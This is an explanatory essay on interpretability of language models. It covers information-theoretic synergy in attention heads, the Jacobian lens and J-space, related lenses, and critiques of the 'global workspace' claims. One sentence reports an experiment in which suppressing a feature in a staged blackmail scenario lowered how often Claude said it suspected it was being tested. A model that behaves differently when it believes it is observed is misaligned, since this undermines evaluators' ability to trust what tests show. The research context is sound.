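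Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and the target is whether the coins match. One coin gives no information about this, but the two together settle it, so they provide one bit of synergy. If the target is the result of a single toss and both sources are photographs of it, they provide one bit of redundancy. There is also unique information, which only one of the sources supplies. The total information that sources X₁ and X₂ give about a target Y is the sum of these parts:

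I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundancy + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergy

The researchers applied this to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They gave each model 60 prompts, ranging from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector as a measure of how active the head was. For each pair of heads, they then measured how much information the pair's activity carried about its own activity at the next token, and how much of this was synergy or redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy, and took the difference between the two ranks. In a fourth model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they did the same with blocks called experts. The model uses only a few of these blocks for each token.

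In all of these models, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. The researchers call the middle region a synergistic core. In Pythia-1B, which has public snapshots from different stages of training, the core was absent at the start and emerged gradually. The researchers also treated the heads as a network, in which heads with stronger synergy or redundancy between them are more closely connected. The synergy network had short routes between heads, while the redundancy network split more clearly into clusters. Earlier work had found a similar arrangement in the human brain, with synergy concentrated in regions that some researchers associate with a global workspace.

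The core also matters for performance. Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on a mathematics benchmark more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, reinforcement learning that updated only the more synergistic half of the heads produced larger gains than updating a random half or the redundant half. With supervised training on worked examples, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

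Some of this follows from the definitions. If two heads carry the same information, the model can lose one and still have that information, but losing either head of a synergistic pair destroys the pair's synergistic information. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) likewise describes synergistic information as collapsing under targeted disturbance while redundant codes degrade gracefully. The random heads also came from the whole network, so their depth could explain part of the effect. A comparison with less synergistic heads in the same layers would help separate the two explanations.

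Synergy also differs from broadcast. When a network copies one piece of content to many heads, the information those heads share counts as redundancy. Two heads can be highly synergistic even if only one later component uses their combined result. The synergistic core is therefore evidence that the middle layers combine information more than the outer layers do, but not that they make particular contents widely available. The measure cannot identify the contents because it reduces each head's output to its length and ignores its direction.

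The method is also poorly suited to finding a sharp line, because it converts measurements into ranks. Ranks are evenly spaced, so any gap between two groups of heads would disappear. The analysis also leaves out the MLP blocks of most of the models, and it considers units only in pairs because a full decomposition over all of them is intractable. Pairs can miss information that only larger groups carry. For example, if three fair coins are tossed, no two of them give any information about whether the number of tails is odd, but all three together give the answer.

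Better evidence that the middle layers share content comes from the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and counted the features active in more than one version. The overlap was greatest in the middle of the network, while features near the beginning and end were mostly specific to one language. In prompts that asked for the opposite of "small", they also replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a suitable opposite of "hot" in all three languages. One representation can therefore serve several output languages, although this test only asked the model to find opposites.

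## The Jacobian lens, a way to read what a model could say

To find widely shared content as a model processes arbitrary text, researchers need a method that doesn't start from a chosen task, as circuit studies do, and that shows what the content is, which measures of synergy don't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens) to identify content that a model could report. In interpretability research, a lens turns an activation from the middle of a network into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The J-lens ranks tokens by how strongly the activation tends to make the model say them, immediately or later in the text.

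### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. Later layers pass the change on, and attention heads carry it to later positions, so the final-layer vectors can change at position t and at every position t′ after it. If δ is small enough, the change at t′ is approximately a matrix times δ:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] δ

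The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final vector changes with entry j of the earlier vector.

These slopes depend on the text, because the network is not linear. The same change may favour a word in one sentence and have no effect on it in another. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobians over starting positions t, over present and later positions t′, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to the model's training data:

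J(ℓ) = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)]

This gives one square matrix for each layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the matrix for its layer and treat the result as if it had come from the final layer. If W is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before it, the readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(ℓ) h))

The lens replaces all the remaining layers with one fixed linear step. Computing J takes many backward passes, which calculate slopes from the output back to earlier layers, but researchers only have to do this once per model. After that, each reading takes little more than a matrix multiplication.

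Several details of the method mattered little. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the default version measures effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the lists noisier. Gurnee and colleagues got broadly similar results when they counted only effects at the same position, counted only effects at later positions, or held attention patterns fixed. Ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to outperform the older lenses on their tests.

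Each row of W J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token at layer ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation. Researchers can therefore measure a single concept without ranking the whole vocabulary, and add its vector to an activation or remove it from one.

### What averaging removes

A model with two-entry activations and a vocabulary of two words is enough to show what the average does. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 1) for "spider", and let the activation be h = (1, 0). Two prompts have the Jacobians

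A = [[1, 0], [1, 0]] and B = [[−1, 0], [1, 0]]

where each inner bracket is a row. Their average is [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Leaving out the rescaling and the softmax, which do not change the ranking here, the possible readings are:

| Matrix applied to h | Result | Score for "the" | Score for "spider" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| A, the first prompt | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B, the second prompt | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
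| The average of A and B | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding matrix directly to activations in the middle of the network. It gives "the" because the activation points in the direction that the final layer uses for "the". The J-lens gives "spider" because, at this earlier layer, the direction (1, 0) raises the score for "spider" in both prompts, while its effect on "the" changes sign between the prompts and cancels in the average.

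Dehaene and Naccache call this averaging the conceptual heart of the method, because it separates content that is generally ready for report from content that happens to affect the output in one context. Because of the averaging, a reading can leave out some of the activation's effects in the current text. In the first prompt, for example, h pushes the model towards "the", but the lens does not show this.

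The cancellation could also hide broadcast content. Suppose a model represents that a statement is false. That representation favours "no" when the model is asked whether the statement is true and "yes" when asked whether it is false. Both answers depend on the representation, but its average effect on each word could be close to zero. The lens would detect the representation only if it also consistently favoured another word, such as "false".

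Another weakness of the average is that a Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens applies it to a whole activation. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, work out when an average of local slopes is also a good overall description. For example, if a number h produces the output h³ and h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting straight line are both 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

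If the activations were Gaussian, meaning that they followed a bell curve in many dimensions, the J-lens would be the best linear prediction of the model's average present and future final-layer vectors. This is only approximately true in a transformer, because its activations are not exactly Gaussian and its outputs also depend on what is at other positions.

Yan and colleagues also found that pairs of starting and later positions contribute very unevenly to the average. In the open model Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs join a position to itself or to a close neighbour, so they mostly concern the next few words. Others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones.

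One test counted the combinations of layer and position where a known unspoken concept appeared in the lens's top ten. The average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when the lens was rebuilt from only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, and fell to 16.5 with only the strongest 1 percent. A high J-lens score is therefore weak evidence that content reaches many later positions, because a few strong connections can produce a high score.

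### The J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has entries, so the J-lens vectors of a layer may well span the whole stream. If a researcher could use as many of them as necessary, in positive or negative amounts, almost any activation would count as sayable content. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time and only nonnegative amounts. For a chosen number k, the J-space is the set of all points of the form

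a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ, with every a ≥ 0

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors. One particular choice of k vectors produces a cone, which for two vectors is the wedge between them. The J-space is the union of the cones for every possible choice.

The word "space" is a little misleading, because the J-space is not a subspace. Imagine a plane with three J-lens vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). If k = 1, the J-space consists of three half-lines that start at the origin, one along each vector. A subspace would contain the sum of any two of its points, but (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1) lies on none of the half-lines. It would also contain the opposite of every point, but (−1, 0), the opposite of (1, 0), is missing.

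If k = 2, the three wedges together cover the whole plane. With k = 1, the activation (3, 1) has a J-space component of (3, 0), its nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder of (0, 1). With k = 2, the same activation is already in the J-space, so there is no remainder. Whether an activation has sayable content left over can therefore depend on k.

To choose k for a real model, Gurnee and colleagues add J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improves the reconstruction less than a comparable random direction would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happens at a median of about 25 vectors, though the number varies with context. They call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary and use different values in different experiments, including 10, 16 and 25. The remainder is whatever a particular k and vocabulary fail to capture, so it may include content that the model could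 put into words.

Finding the exact nearest point would be impossible in practice, because there are roughly 10¹⁰⁰ ways to choose 25 tokens from 100,000. The researchers instead use an approximate method called gradient pursuit, which builds a combination step by step, looking each time for vectors that match what the combination doesn't yet explain.

This sparse decomposition can give a different list from the ordinary ranking. The vectors for "spider" and "spiders" probably point in similar directions, so both may rank near the top. Once the decomposition includes one of them, including the other would add little. The decomposition is therefore better suited than the ranking to listing active concepts.

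### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, so it assumes that a middle layer already uses the same directions as the final one. It works well near the output but is unreliable in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work in which the logit lens was biased toward certain tokens and failed altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. That earlier work also proposed the tuned lens, which trains a linear map plus a constant for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction.

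A lens that predicts the model's answer well can hide the steps that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt that required it to identify Mars and then name the planet's colour. The J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but it produced only fragments before 58 percent of the model's depth. The tuned lens listed "red" from 38 percent onwards, crowding out the intermediate step.

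They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken concept in advance. These covered multi-step facts, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. A lens scored well if the concept came near the top of its list at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small for multi-step facts and associations and considerable for the other four.

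The tuned lens came last overall and found almost nothing on the association and rhyme prompts. In both sets, the token after the position being read was a full stop or a line break, so predicting the next token revealed nothing useful. In the early layers, the linear part of the tuned lens hardly changes the activation, and its advantage in prediction comes from the added constant, which is the same for every text.

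The comparison measures how often a lens finds a word the researchers already had in mind. It does not measure how many irrelevant words appear beside it, so it does not show how far to trust a list when the right answer is unknown. The researchers separately tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On the multi-step prompts, removing the J-lens direction for the unspoken concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding direction found by either of the other lenses.

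Results on open models show a difference in the same direction but suggest that it can be modest. *J-Space*, a 2026 article on the Hugging Face platform, applies the J-lens and the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a model with 34 layers, after the words "the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for words that Minerva-7B represents but does not say. In the middle layers, the J-lens detected these words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21. For a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens listed other painters 16 percent of the way through the model, where the logit lens found nothing related. From 64 percent onwards, the two lists were almost the same.

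Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure and is very useful in practice. This makes it less likely that the structure is an artefact of averaging Jacobians. However, the two lenses do not provide independent evidence, because the output of both is limited to the model's vocabulary.

### Concepts longer than one token

Many concepts have no token of their own. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. Llama 3.1 8B needs the concept of a black hole to answer "event horizon", but the J-lens shows only "black", in eighth place. Averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" would not solve this, because "hole black" has the same average.

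Gurnee and colleagues propose two extensions. For the first, the template lens, they chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that stop just before each word would naturally appear. They record the model's activation at the end of every passage. If μ(w) is the average for the word w, μ the average for all the words, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations vary, the vector for w is

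(Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ(w) − μ)

The subtraction isolates what distinguishes contexts that lead up to w. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and the small number λ keeps the calculation stable. In the Gaussian case, this vector approximates how an activation affects the probability of saying w, for the same reason that average slopes are linked to best-fitting lines.

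The template lens found unspoken concepts about equally well whether they were one token long or four, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. Swapping the template vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven also changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of the two names did not. The model therefore uses some content in reasoning that has no J-lens vector of its own.

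The template lens learns from the contexts that precede a word, so it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It also lists a few words for many texts where they are irrelevant. Its vocabulary has to be fixed in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model.

The second extension, the oracle lens, can produce phrases that were not listed beforehand. One auxiliary model learns to convert a phrase into a template vector. The researchers then freeze that model and train a second one to propose phrases whose vectors, combined with nonnegative weights, reconstruct as much of the activation as possible. For code with a bug, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the mistake. The phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling to even out the variation across directions.

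Gong and colleagues offer an alternative called Concept Lens that needs less computation. It takes promising first tokens from an existing lens, has the model complete them into concepts given the original prompt, and then scores each concept against the activation. On 2,400 prompts and five open models, the right concept ranked in the top ten 36.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 21.7 percent for the template lens. The figure was 54.5 percent when Concept Lens started from the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens with a modified backward pass. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides the J-lens and R-lens for several models.

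When Gong and colleagues supplied the right concept as a candidate, it ranked in the top ten on 80 to 99 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Most failures thus occurred because the right phrase was missing from the candidates. The activations often closely matched a concept that no single token could name, which is a good reason not to treat everything outside the single-token J-space as routine.

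Adding a phrase to the vocabulary can only enlarge the J-space for a given k, so better coverage of the activations is not enough to show that the phrase belongs to a workspace. Researchers still have to test whether the model can report the concept and use it in different tasks.

### Lists without structure, unreadable entries and silent layers

Even with a larger vocabulary, the J-lens would still produce a flat list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", with no indication of how they relate. After a text in which Alice is tall and Bob is cool, a list with both names and both traits would not show who is tall. If the model answers such questions correctly, it must represent the relation somehow, and it might broadcast that relation along with the words, but the J-lens cannot show whether it does.

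Some lists make no sense. They may reflect noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content that the researchers failed to recognise. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often such lists occur. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* expects many false positives, from both the method and people's interpretations of it, and recommends the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. An intervention can then test whether a listed word corresponds to something the model uses.

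In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lists are mostly noise. These layers may contain only low-level content that is not ready for report, or they may contain reportable content in a form that the lens cannot read. Measurements by Yan and colleagues make the second explanation more plausible, because the errors from nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations in Qwen3-8B were larger in layers further from the output. The painters also appeared at 16 percent of depth in Minerva-7B, which shows that an early layer can contain readable concepts, at least on one question in one model. Noisy lists in an early layer are therefore poor evidence that the processing there is routine.

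### Erik Hoel's objection

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the choice of starting point undermines the comparison with consciousness. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, he describes what the lens measures as "smeared reportability", a disposition to report averaged over contexts. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions about what a system is conscious of with what they infer from the system's behaviour, usually from its reports. Hoel argues that if the predictions also come from the system's disposition to report, the two can hardly differ, so no result would count against the theory. He calls this problem strict dependency.

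He also thinks the additional findings are less surprising than they look. In his view, Gurnee and colleagues dropped the parts of workspace theory that language models clearly lack, such as modules and feedback, and kept the parts that naturally go with reportability. He asks how content could be reportable without taking part in internal reasoning or generalisation. Broadcast might mean only that later layers are more likely to use highly reportable information, and ignition only that the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous prompt. The J-space could just as well be an inner monologue or a gradual conversion of internal processing into output. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, he also doubts that the Jacobian deserves its prominence, because the logit lens finds much of the same structure.

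The main reply is that only the first of the five criteria, report, is built into the lens. Gurnee and colleagues searched for representations that the model could put into words, then found that these also met the other four criteria. Dehaene and Naccache emphasise the same point. The reply works only if the representations could have failed those four tests.

Content can affect what a model says without being used in its reasoning. The model might have used one representation to say "spider" and another to work out the number of legs. Changing the first would then have changed the word but not the number.

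The comparison between lenses is also evidence that the J-space is more than a conversion into output. Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than both of the other lenses but finds unspoken steps better. This evidence is not conclusive, because the J-lens also measures effects on later words, and the model might say an unspoken step later.

The reply defends a claim about how the model uses information, which further experiments can refute, but it does not make the lens a test for experience. Gurnee and colleagues do not use the lens that way, so Hoel's argument about falsifiability applies mainly to people who would treat a J-lens list as a record of what Claude consciously experiences. Hoel's argument also challenges anyone who, like Dehaene and Naccache, equates consciousness with entry into a workspace, because they need evidence for that view that does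 not depend on reports.

### Broadcast content without a name

The reply is much weaker for content that the lens cannot match to a word. The experiments start with nameable content and test whether the model uses it widely, so they don't test whether all widely used content has a name. A model might represent the layout of a room, or how promising a line of argument is, in a form that many circuits use but that doesn't make any particular word more likely on average. The J-lens would probably show nothing recognisable, and the sparse decomposition would put this content in the remainder with the routine processing.

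Gurnee and colleagues test what the remainder can do, but they use concepts, such as countries, that the vocabulary already has words for. If a model relies mostly on the nameable part of its representation of China when it reasons about China, that is little evidence about content with no nameable part. The results can therefore support the existence of a set of broadcast representations more firmly than the claim that everything outside the set is routine.

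Researchers looking for broadcast content that has no name would have to choose candidates without using words. They could start with SAE features that many components read, change them to see whether several different tasks depend on them, and only then check whether the lens detects them. One place to look could be models that can generate images, which Gurnee and colleagues predict could develop a visual component in their workspace. They think words may have a privileged role in a language model because it can act only by producing tokens.

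## What the readouts contain and what they leave out

When a user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they took 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol and that all their pain is gone, the J-lens list at the word "is" contains "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, it contains "safely", "safe" and "maximum". These lists match neither the current word nor the next one, "gone", and the user has not asked for anything yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives many such examples from the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured readouts, without disturbing the computation, to find out where such content occurs, how much of an activation it accounts for and when it changes.

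### The middle band

In about the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. In the last few layers, they converge on the token that the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues call these regions "sensory" and "motor", by analogy with the brain, and treat the layers in between, from about 38 to 92 percent of depth, as the workspace layers. Three statistics of the readouts change at roughly these depths:

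| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Peakedness | Near zero | Higher | Falls |
| Persistence | Near chance | High | Falls towards chance |

Next-token accuracy is how often the top of the list includes the model's own first choice for the next token.

Peakedness shows whether a few tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. The researchers measure it by excess kurtosis, which for scores x with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

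average of ((x − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

The fourth power in kurtosis weights extreme scores heavily. Excess kurtosis is 0 for a bell curve, −2 if half of the tokens score 1 and the other half 0, and about 95 if only one token in a hundred scores 1 and the rest 0.

Persistence is how often the same token ranks first in the list at two nearby positions, compared with the rate when the positions are shuffled. It is low if the list changes with every word and high if a topic or an assessment stays in the list as the text continues.

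A fourth measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares layers. It computes the similarities between all pairs of J-lens vectors within each layer, then checks how well two layers' sets of similarities match. If "spider" is close to "ant" and far from "Tuesday" in both layers, the layers count as similar, even if each vector's direction differs between the two layers. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5 has an early block of similar layers, a long middle block and a short late one.

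The four measures agree, but they are not independent, because all of them depend on the lens, which may be unable to read the early layers. In those layers, the J-lens vectors differ from one another in only a few dimensions, so a readout depends on a small part of the activation. The model's response to ambiguous words is better evidence of a real change near 38 percent, because Gurnee and colleagues could measure it without the lens.

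Persistence has a further problem. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of the averaged response as a product:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ is high if the effect stays the same across later positions, and ρ_c is high if it stays the same across texts. A document's topic has a steady effect over many positions, but word type changes constantly, so much of its effect cancels out in the average. The lens therefore favours slowly changing content before anyone measures persistence.

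This preference cannot explain the whole pattern, because the averaging is the same at every layer but persistence is high only in the middle layers. The version of the lens that counts only effects at the same position, and so does not average over later positions, gave similar results.

### Where the edges are soft

The sampled layers are about four percentage points of depth apart, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing makes the blocks look sharper than they are. In some models, the transition is more gradual or the blocks split into smaller ones. Even in Sonnet 4.5, the cosine similarity between J-lens and logit-lens vectors rises gradually after the onset, from near 0 to about 0.7 over roughly 20 percentage points of depth. A similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

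The late boundary, at 92 percent, has less support than the early one. The researchers drew it partly after the fact, and they have no principled definition of what separates a workspace representation from an output representation. Sometimes the difference is obvious. For example, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the readouts from the middle layers included "fruit", "imagine" and "orange", while those from the last layers included "edly", the rest of the word. But when the content the model has worked out is also the next word, this contrast is missing, and the next token does sometimes appear in the middle layers.

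Most of these measurements come from one team's work on Sonnet 4.5. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the core claims about the J-space on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He is not convinced by all the details about its structure, and suspects that some have other explanations or will not hold in other models.

### How much of an activation is readable

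Even in the middle band, the J-space component of an activation is small. Gurnee and colleagues broke activations down into about 25 J-lens vectors, the number a typical activation seems to contain, and measured how much more of the activations' variance these explain than the same number of random directions. The difference was at most 10 percent of the variance in each of the five layers they report.

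The other 90 percent can't be assumed to be routine processing, because the proportions are similar within the representation of a single nameable concept. To get such a representation, the researchers asked the model to tell them about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, built from 16 J-lens vectors, made up a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the result. Most of what distinguishes a concept such as France from other concepts inside the model therefore lies outside the J-space component, even though the model can report the concept.

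Variance is also a poor guide to importance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favoured by the lens can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. For example, an activation might have two independent entries, with only the second affecting the output. The lens is the same however much either entry varies, and it picks out the second. If the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1, the second accounts for 1/101 of the variance, or about 1 percent. If the standard deviations are swapped, it accounts for about 99 percent.

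The method does not guarantee a low share, so the low share is a finding about Sonnet 4.5. But a component with a small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output, and the size of the remainder does not show how many tasks can use it.

### Which features line up with the lens

SAE features make it possible to count contents instead of measuring a share of variance. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to each feature's direction as if it were an activation, then computed the excess kurtosis of the resulting scores. A high value means that the feature points mainly towards a few tokens. They counted a feature as aligned with the J-space if its kurtosis passed a baseline, and excluded output features, which mostly promote the next token. They classed a feature as an output feature if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10 percent of the cases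 where the feature was most active. The remaining aligned features made up at most about 15 percent of the dictionary at any layer.

One aligned feature responds to numerical limits. Its top lens tokens are "limits", "Limit" and the same word in other languages, and it is active on phrases such as "strictly positive" and "restricted by a half-plane", where the model is not about to write "limit". Its kurtosis is 20.9. The features with low kurtosis include one for the loop variable in code that counts down (0.3), one for the first digit of a page range in a citation (0.5) and one for section headings in academic papers (0.3). The researchers found that syntax and bookkeeping features like these dominate the low end, as one would expect if routine content stays outside the J-space.

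However, kurtosis is a continuous score. Most features score low and a long tail scores higher, so the figure of 15 percent depends on where the researchers put the cut-off, and the cut-off creates at least part of the division between "in" and "out". The feature for limits scores higher than 99.9 percent of all features, so nearly all the other features above the cut-off are less sharply peaked.

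Dehaene and Naccache interpret the high kurtosis of the J-space as a sign of something more discrete. They argue that human conscious thought relies on symbols that are either present or absent, and that a continuous system imitating such symbols would show "spiky" activity. High kurtosis alone cannot confirm this, because a smooth distribution with long tails also has high kurtosis. In the later part of the workspace layers, features aligned with the J-space are active less often than average but more strongly, which fits their interpretation somewhat better.

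The description of unaligned features as mostly syntax and bookkeeping calls for caution, partly because the averaging suppresses fast-changing information such as word type. Some of this pattern therefore follows from the method. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that give later positions an oscillating weight, which makes them sensitive to faster changes, and demonstrate them on an artificial task. Applying these lenses to the unaligned features would help show how much the standard lens misses because of averaging.

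Labels based on the texts where a feature is most active can also mislead. One feature was most active on passages from hoaxes and April Fools' papers, and its lens tokens were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The passages were about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms in Tallinn and the Hubble constant, which suggests a label like "technical exposition". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the feature in a staged blackmail scenario, the number of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. The label could be corrected here because the lens tokens described the feature well. If an equally abstract feature had no suitable word in the vocabulary, the lens wouldn't reveal the mistake, and the feature could pass for bookkeeping.

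### The same text under different questions

The measurements so far describe what is readable in general. To find out whether readability depends on the task, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passages after each of two questions. One asked it to predict the next word, which requires the model to be sensitive to some property of the text but not to name it. The other asked it to name that property. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the top ten lens tokens.

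In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model was asked to predict that word, it answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared anywhere in the readouts. When it was asked for the word's part of speech, it answered correctly, and words for adjectives appeared at three positions. Likewise, in a passage that called for the past tense, "past" appeared in the readouts only when the question was about time. Four more passages tested British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone. The property's name appeared at few or no positions when the model was asked to predict the next word, and at several when it was asked about the property. The predicted words always fitted the property, such as "colour" after British spellings, so the model was using the information in both conditions.

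Because the text is the same, the difference must come from the question, but it could come from the question's wording as well as from the task. In the experiments where the model copied a sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt was enough to put it in the readout on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. A question about parts of speech might likewise prime "adjective" even if the model doesn't need to report it. A useful control would mention parts of speech in passing and then ask for the next word.

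The model is also preparing to say "adjective" under only one of the two questions, and the lens measures how ready the model is to say a word. But a word can appear in the readouts without being the answer. When the model had to give only the first letter of a line's character count, numbers appeared at even more positions than when it had to state the count.

Independent work on models that process images supports the finding that readouts depend on the task. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, built one Jacobian lens for the part of a model that encodes the image and another for the part that combines the image with the question and writes the answer. The first lens can read objects and colours before the model has combined the image with any text. In the second, the highly ranked concepts change with the question, even when the image is the same. The pattern held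 across several model families and sizes, although the models' internal organisation differed.

Huang and Wang also followed a model through training. Concepts became readable early, while reliable selection according to the question developed later, which suggests that selection is a separate ability from having readable content. Doubts about the lens itself remain, because the study's lenses rely on the same kind of averaging. The study also shows how much a readout can depend on its preparation. The raw lists for image content had much the same tokens at the top whatever the picture showed, and the name of the object was far down. Huang and Wang therefore subtract the average activation for a set of ordinary photographs before they read the image.

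### Imagining that JavaScript is Python

The paired questions show that the readout changes with the task, but not whether the rest of the activation changes too. A question about tense might change how the model represents tense throughout the activation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by telling the model to imagine something false about a text. For example, they put "Imagine that the following code is written in Python" before a piece of JavaScript. They also asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past tense, that a noun was a verb, and that a lowercase word was in capitals. Each of the four categories had 24 texts.

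They took two measurements at the positions of the text. One was the J-lens score of words that name the imagined property, such as "python". The other was a probe for the property itself. To build the probe, they subtracted the average activation on texts without the property from the average on texts that actually had it, then used 25 J-lens vectors to remove the J-space component from the difference. The probe could therefore detect the property only through the non-J-space remainder.

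| Condition | Name of the property in the readout | Probe of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to imagine the property | Typically rises by several standard deviations | Stays within about one standard deviation of the baseline |
| Text that really has the property | Rises in some categories but hardly in others | Rises by three to six standard deviations |

Each measurement can therefore change without the other. Tense is the clearest case in the second row. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the list.

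This is the best observational evidence for two kinds of representation, because it separates them in both directions on the same four properties. It is weaker evidence that instructions cannot affect the remainder at all. The researchers built the probe from differences between real texts, and Python contains different words and symbols from JavaScript. An instruction cannot change the symbols in the text, so a probe that mostly detects them would give the same reading whatever the model imagined. The model might also represent imagined Python along some other direction in the remainder. To test for that, researchers could train a second probe to distinguish activations with and without the instruction, again after removing the J-space component.

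### Presence and use

A readout shows that content is present in a certain form, but not that the model uses it. "Spanish" appears in the readouts about as often when Sonnet 4.5 continues a Spanish passage as when it has to name the language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changes the model's answer about the language, but the continuation stays in Spanish. Someone who saw only the readouts could not have told the two tasks apart. Huang and Wang cite a similar problem in image models, which can answer a question wrongly even though the information they need is readable in their activations.

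Information missing from the readouts may still have been broadcast. The word "unacceptable" shows that the model used the part of speech, although no word for it appeared in the readouts. The lists would look the same whether the information stayed in a routine format throughout or the model passed it on in a widely usable form that does not match the token "adjective".

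## Swapping one concept to see which tasks depend on it

Readouts cannot show which of the listed concepts Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses for a task, so researchers also change the concepts and see whether the result changes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly does this with the lens-coordinate swap, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation and leaves the rest unchanged. If swapping Spanish and French makes the model answer as though a Spanish passage were in French, the answer depended on the J-space representation of the language. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used the same information in another form, or the swap may have been too weak or in the wrong direction.

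Dehaene and Naccache say that an experiment like this "remains a dream for neuroscientists", who cannot replace one thought in a person's mind with another.

### How a swap works

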